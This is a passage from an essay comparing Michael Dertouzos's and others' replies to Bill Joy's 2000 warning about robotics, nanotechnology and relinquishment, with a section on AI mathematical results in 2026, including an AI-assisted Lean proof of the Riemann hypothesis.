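Researchers had long been training neural networks when Dertouzos wrote. Epoch AI's database includes models trained as early as 1950. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, the design that Gundlach and colleagues used as their starting point, in 1997, three years before the column. The transformer was not introduced until 2017, and nobody in 2000 had the data or the computing power to train a large one.

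One critical technology was already visible, but the transformer was not. As a rough estimate, if the transformer was worth a factor of 350 in 2023 and training budgets were growing about fourfold a year, developers with only LSTMs would have been about four years behind. That delay is real but short compared with the 26 years since the column.

Dertouzos knew about machine learning, but he wrote in his book that it would need new discoveries before it became useful. He did not foresee how far an existing method would improve with more computing and data. This weakens his claim about the research horizon but supports his argument about forecasting, since the director of one of the world's leading computer science laboratories could not identify the technology that would matter most. Kurzweil and Moravec, who based their predictions on growth in computing power, came closer to being right,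 but a government in 2000 would have had trouble knowing whether to believe them or Dertouzos.

### Machines that reason

By late 2026, AI systems could reason well enough to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

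The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's mathematical library. Several independent checking programs, including two formally proved never to accept a false proof, then accepted it, which they would not have done if it had merely imitated the style of mathematics.

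There were other such results that year. In May an internal OpenAI model solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number to grow only barely faster than *n*. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later put δ at 0.014. Independent mathematicians checked that proof by hand. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

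Dertouzos's test was whether machines could reason with common sense, and proving a theorem is mainly evidence that they can reason. But AI systems are no longer restricted to narrow contexts, as MIT's speech programs were. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used a version of Claude to run his own check of the proof on his university's computers. Rubinstein (2026) says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he also used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the proof for human readers.

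These results also bear on the question about Socrates. Computers have now helped people prove something nobody had proved in 167 years, even though word processors may not have improved anyone's philosophy. Dertouzos guessed that machine learning might partly succeed sometime in the 21st century, and it did so in about the first quarter.

### Robots and replicators

Joy's forecast was closer on intelligence than on robots. Machines that can reason arrived before 2030, but they run in data centers rather than robot bodies. His hardware forecast, which amounted to a doubling every 18 months, has also been fairly accurate. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled about every 20 months since 2023. But Joy expected molecular electronics to sustain the trend, and chipmakers still use silicon.

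No robot species exists, and just over three years remain until 2030. Joy expected such a species to be only "a small step" from the first intelligent robot. The closest parallel in 2026 is in software, where AI systems may take over the research that produces better AI systems. Whether that process would speed up or die out depends on how much extra progress each increase in research effort brings. Epoch AI reports that some estimates of this are above the threshold for runaway growth and others are below it.

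A shortage of computing power could also hold it back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a system's capability only up to a ceiling set by its training compute. If compute is 10 in some unit, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving them further does nothing without more chips. If AI works anything like this, the step that Joy considered small would require many new data centers.

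The nanotechnology forecasts have done worst. Joy's 20-year forecast for assemblers expired in 2020. Kurzweil wrote that people in the field expected self-replicating nanotechnology to be feasible "in the 2020s, if not sooner". Nobody has built such a machine, and three years of the decade remain. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, whose book had given Joy the gray goo scenario, argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. Kurzweil had called nanotechnology the inevitable result of a trend toward miniaturization. That trend made chips smaller and cheaper for decades without producing an assembler, so exponential growth in one technology is a poor guide to when another will arrive.

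### More than imagination

Dertouzos wanted AI research to continue until something more than imagination supported the fears about it. In November 2026 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling it the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He added that a week earlier, forecasters had not expected it until 2035. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not weapons grade but comes from a process that might get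 there. The proof is solid evidence of what AI can do, but the claim that AI will go on to endanger humanity is still an inference, and it depends partly on how far AI can improve itself before it runs short of chips.

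## How did Dertouzos's answer differ from the other responses to Joy?

Dertouzos joined an argument already five months old. Replies to Joy had been appearing since April. In July, Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had also taken his case to CNN and several Aspen Institute forums.

The people who replied to Joy disagreed about whether the dangers were real and near, and whether anyone could or should give up the research. Dertouzos doubted that intelligent robots were in sight and rejected relinquishment. John Seely Brown, Xerox's chief scientist, and Paul Duguid, a Berkeley researcher, had expressed similar doubts about robots in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). Kurzweil, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), took the dangers seriously but opposed giving up whole fields. So did Max More, a philosopher who wanted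 people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

| | Were the dangers real and near? | Should people give up the research? | What would protect people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Yes, within about 30 years | Yes, where it is too dangerous | Inspections and an oath for scientists |
| Dertouzos | Nobody knew, and intelligent machines were not in sight | No, because nobody can foresee the effects | Reason, feeling and faith together, with some safeguards |
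| Brown and Duguid | Worth serious thought, but mostly distant | They relied on society to restrain it case by case | Governments, courts, markets and protest |
| Kurzweil | Yes, with pathogens first | Only particular practices and designs | Ethical rules, regulation, defenses and surveillance |
| More | Yes for nanotechnology and AI, hardly for genetics | No, apart from voluntary limits on some designs | Faster progress in open societies |

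### Brakes outside the laboratory

Brown and Duguid compared Joy's forecast with old forecasts about nuclear power. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of their reply, they cite R. M. Langer, a Caltech physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would heat and light every home and that a power plant the size of a typewriter would run a car. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Brown and Duguid blamed "tunnel vision," saying the forecasters had looked only at the technology and missed the protesters, regulators, worried neighbors and treaties that slowed it down.

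Dertouzos also relied on a history of failed predictions, but he thought the failures showed that people cannot see where technology is going, whereas Brown and Duguid thought people had been steering it all along. Their recent example was genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. After protests, Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up in other crops. The prospect of such costs gives companies a reason to be careful even without a ban.

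These cases help Joy more than Brown and Duguid acknowledged. Monsanto stopped a line of research because people objected to where it was leading, which is fairly close to relinquishment. But nuclear plants and cornfields are large and easy to find, whereas Joy worried about small groups working with ordinary equipment. Much of the opposition to nuclear power also followed accidents, and Joy feared accidents from which nobody could recover. The restraints on modified crops also proved weaker than they looked. A supporter had told the New York Times that food biotechnology was "dead", yet most of the corn and soybeans American farmers now grow are genetically modified.

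In the 2001 version, Brown and Duguid added that anything that copies itself needs materials and energy from its surroundings, and suggested looking there for ways to limit its spread. This could work well against a nanomachine that needs a rare ingredient, but would help less against a human virus, which needs only human hosts.

Brown and Duguid's view of robots was close to Dertouzos's. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense. They argued that this was because people learn to speak and think by living among other people, and robots have no social life. That argument has aged as badly as Dertouzos's remark about the research horizon, because language models learned a great deal from people's writing without living among people.

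They were more generous to Joy than Dertouzos was. They compared him to Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would end in starvation, and to H. G. Wells, who expected technology to crush society. They argued that both men helped prevent what they had predicted, because people who have been warned can act. By that reasoning, Joy's essay could be one of the brakes he said were missing. But when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show whether the warning prevented it or was never needed.

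Dertouzos trusted people rather than institutions and accepted regulation only as a partial remedy. Brown and Duguid's position has an advantage, since a regulator can stop a careless company even if the proportion of careless people never changes. Institutions can also expand as the danger grows. Brown and Duguid thought that transformative technologies might require new institutions, although they could not promise that anybody would build them in time.

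### Why faster computers might disappoint

Dertouzos asserted that chips do not get smarter by getting faster, but he explained little. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, gave a much fuller explanation two months later in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). Lanier accepted much the same hardware forecast as Joy but doubted that anyone could write software to match. He argued that programs break before they bend, and that the larger they get, the more work it takes to keep their old and new parts compatible.

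Lanier joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the robots. He also gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. This took an hour around 1990, but in 2000 it had to run overnight on a far better laptop. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the data. If it grows with the square of the data, doubling both the data and the speed of the chip makes the job take twice as long.

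Joy did not entirely disagree. In a Wired interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he said that a personal computer was now 25 times as fast as a supercomputer from 30 years before, but that "the software isn't 25 times better". He saw this as an opportunity for programmers.

Lanier considered whether a neural network might grow until it could rewrite its own operating system, but dismissed the idea because the parts of a system that change quickly seem unable to change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a drug, for example, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Still, he claimed only that Moore's law would not overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", of which the transformer was arguably one.

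He also expected bad software to hinder biotechnology. Each company's programs worked in isolation, so tired researchers would have to carry data from one to another. But making a dangerous organism may not require good software. The Australian researchers who made mousepox deadlier did it by accident.

### What Kurzweil would have given up

Kurzweil wrote that he often ended up defending Joy in debates, because Joy's critics were "quite shortsighted in their skepticism" about what was feasible. He would also call Dertouzos shortsighted. Kurzweil expected pathogens more destructive than an atomic bomb to come first, and self-copying nanomachines later.

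Kurzweil and Joy differed on how much to give up. Kurzweil rejected abandoning fields such as nanotechnology, but he supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous practices or designs. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, Eric Drexler's nanotechnology organization, that nobody should develop machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture," in which machines would have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server and would stop multiplying if the server stopped sending them.

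Both examples concern nanotechnology. Kurzweil acknowledged that the broadcast design does not work for living cells, which carry their own instructions in DNA. He hoped that nanotechnology might eventually replace DNA with something easier to control, but he offered no comparable rule for the pathogens he expected much sooner.

Another difficulty with fine-grained relinquishment is that it requires people to separate the bad parts of a technology from the good. Kurzweil quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who argued that this is impossible because progress in medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and much else. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks were deeply entangled, which is a good reason not to abandon a whole field. Separating them is probably easier with a design than with a field, since an engineer can leave out a machine's ability to copy itself and keep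 the rest.

For everything else Kurzweil relied largely on defenses, with computer viruses as his test case. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but protective software had kept the damage to less than 0.1 percent of the networks' benefits, by his estimate. He conceded that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and argued that people would respond far more intensely to something that did. They probably would, but many victims might die before the response came. Joy was not reassured even about computers. He told Reiss that "hope is a lousy defense" and that only luck had kept anyone from sending around a virus that erased people's disks.

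Technology Review called Kurzweil's letter in reply to Dertouzos's column an "impassioned response," but much of it matches *Promise and Peril*, in places word for word, and only a few passages deal with Dertouzos. The printed letter leaves out fine-grained relinquishment and goes straight from rejecting broad bans to listing safeguards. Dertouzos could therefore agree to the whole list without saying whether he would give up any design. He might well have accepted the Foresight Institute's rule, since it was an ethical guideline and he accepted those. But that would have meant admitting that people can sometimes tell in advance that something is too dangerous to build.

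### Who would enforce it?

Kurzweil argued that a broad ban would drive research underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation and give terrorists a monopoly on the expertise. He also called relinquishment "economic suicide" for any person, company or nation that tried it. This economic argument is strong against stopping alone but weaker against a treaty that also stops rivals, though such a treaty would have to be enforced.

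Max More thought nobody could enforce relinquishment. States had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no hope of policing every company, government and hidden group in the world. He also thought six billion people would not give up technologies that offered them cures and military power. He argued that a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to everybody else. He added that past attempts to restrict knowledge had meant burning books and putting science under state control.

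The history of Joy's own precedent supports this objection, since the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. But Kurzweil goes too far when he says research would continue "unimpeded" after a ban, because people working in secret have trouble hiring, buying equipment and checking their results with colleagues. A ban could slow them down without stopping them, and the delay might be worth having. Kurzweil made this argument for his own proposal, fine-grained relinquishment, in a letter to Wired that *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to the Extropians mailing list, reproduces. He wrote that his proposal would not solve the problem by itself but would allow more time to develop defenses. A broader ban would do the same only if it held back attackers more than the people working on defenses.

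Fine-grained relinquishment is also hard to enforce. More pointed out that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse even this limited form. A terrorist has no reason to build nanomachines that need permission from a server. More thought such designs could reduce accidents, but that only more advanced knowledge could protect people from attacks. The novelist Vernor Vinge, in another letter that *Responses to Joy in Wired* quotes, liked Kurzweil's idea but warned against any relinquishment that needs "nonrelinquished enforcement", where the police keep a technology to stop others from having it.

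Dertouzos made little of this objection, although Joy had invited it more than any other by admitting how hard verification would be. His argument therefore applies more widely. If someone had invented a reliable way to inspect laboratories, Kurzweil and More would have lost much of their case, but Dertouzos would still have said that people do not know which research to stop. However, he never considered how his own advice would work. He wanted people to stop when danger was imminent, which would also require companies and governments to stop together, at short notice, perhaps after years of investment. Obvious danger might make agreement easier, but it might also make a race to finish first more likely.

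### More's moral argument

Max More went further than the others in calling relinquishment "ethically appalling". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may win them eternity in heaven. By the same logic, giving up research would be the obvious choice if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the chance of extinction. But he thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of success and would condemn billions of people to diseases that the new technologies might cure. He counted aging among these diseases and described ordinary death as the "serial extinction" of humanity.

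The harms are real, but More arrived at his total by assuming that Joy wanted to stop all genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, along with "all associated fields". Joy had written only of certain technologies within them. And although each death is a loss, extinction, unlike individual deaths, would leave no one alive to have children or look for cures.

More then argued that relinquishment might be wrong even if it did improve the odds of survival. Drawing on Nietzsche, he placed the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits above survival. He was candid about this, but his position would expose everyone to a risk for the sake of values that many of them do not hold. He had mocked Joy for expecting six billion people to read the Dalai Lama and accept relinquishment, although those people had not agreed to live by Nietzsche's values either.

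More and Dertouzos both wanted research to continue, but for almost opposite reasons. Dertouzos took comfort in his belief that human nature stays the same. More hoped to use technology to "debug human nature", by which he meant that people should learn how their emotions work and change the ones that make them irrational and destructive. If this is possible, the ratio of good people to evil ones, which Dertouzos thought was constant, could improve, though people could also use the same techniques to make it worse.

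### Readers who took Joy's side

Some of the hostile replies were personal. Virginia Postrel's column in Reason, *Joy, to the World*, appeared under a line that called Joy's essay "a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto", and More accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier work on the dangers of nanotechnology.

Wired's own readers were kinder to Joy. The July 2000 issue carried about ten pages of letters from 85 people, and *Responses to Joy in Wired* reports that most were generally favorable. This is more believable because it comes from an opponent of Joy's, who had expected the readers to attack him as members of the mailing list had and was disappointed that they didn't. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling called it healthy for a prominent technologist to come forward with a moral crisis. The publisher Tim O'Reilly wished that political leaders would be moved by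 Joy's words. The Harvard Crimson reported a similar mood at Joy's Harvard talk that May, where one audience member called him a courageous heretic for speaking out against unrestrained growth.

Many of the letters agreed with Joy's forebodings, and all of them, according to the post, applauded Joy and Wired for raising the subject. A reader could do that without supporting relinquishment, and could still side with Kurzweil on what to do. The post's author feared that this distinction would not last, and that every interest group would soon have its own list of things for other people to relinquish.

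### What Joy said later

Joy told Reiss in December 2003 that he stood by everything he had written. He said that very few of the criticisms had been well considered, and that the most interesting ones were about what needed to be done. He did not name Dertouzos or any other critic. He said he had left out detailed solutions because they would have made the essay less striking, and that he had published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post soon afterwards. He had since written two book manuscripts. The first was a warning, which he thought people no longer needed after September 11. The second was about remedies, and he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with them.

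Joy's essay had called for verification on an unprecedented scale, but he now said that centralized strategies did not work, that he was not asking the government to enforce limits, and that scientists had to police themselves. This partly answers the fear of a police state, but it would not stop people who ignore their colleagues' rules. When asked what would make scientists accept limits, Joy answered, "Catastrophe." Dertouzos had wanted people to wait for a sign of real danger, but Joy now expected them to wait until something worse happened.

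In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed that it was extremely foolish for the government to put the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in a public database. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed some 50 million people. In *A recipe for destruction* (2005), an opinion piece for the New York Times, Joy and Kurzweil argued that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon. They considered it more dangerous to publish than the design of an atomic bomb, because using it would take no plutonium or enriched uranium and a release could kill many more people.

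The piece supplied a fine-grained rule for biology, which Kurzweil's essay had lacked. Kurzweil and Joy suggested that scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the influenza virus was so deadly, and share the full genome only with researchers who could give suitable assurances about security. They did not ask anyone to stop studying influenza. Supporters of publication replied that open data would help scientists everywhere prepare for the next pandemic. Both sides could describe the benefits and dangers they were weighing, and neither needed to predict the whole future of biotechnology. Timing was the harder problem, since Kurzweil and Joy admitted that withdrawing the genome now would be like trying to get horses back into a barn.

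Kurzweil and Joy also called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses against biological viruses, a proposal that the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* quoted at length. Joy was still arguing for limits on access to dangerous information in *How much do we need to know?*, an interview for New Scientist (Huang, 2006). By then, although Joy had ruled out such defenses in 2000, his venture capital firm had announced a $200 million fund for companies working on pandemics and biodefense. Huang presented the fund as a way of putting Joy's message into action.
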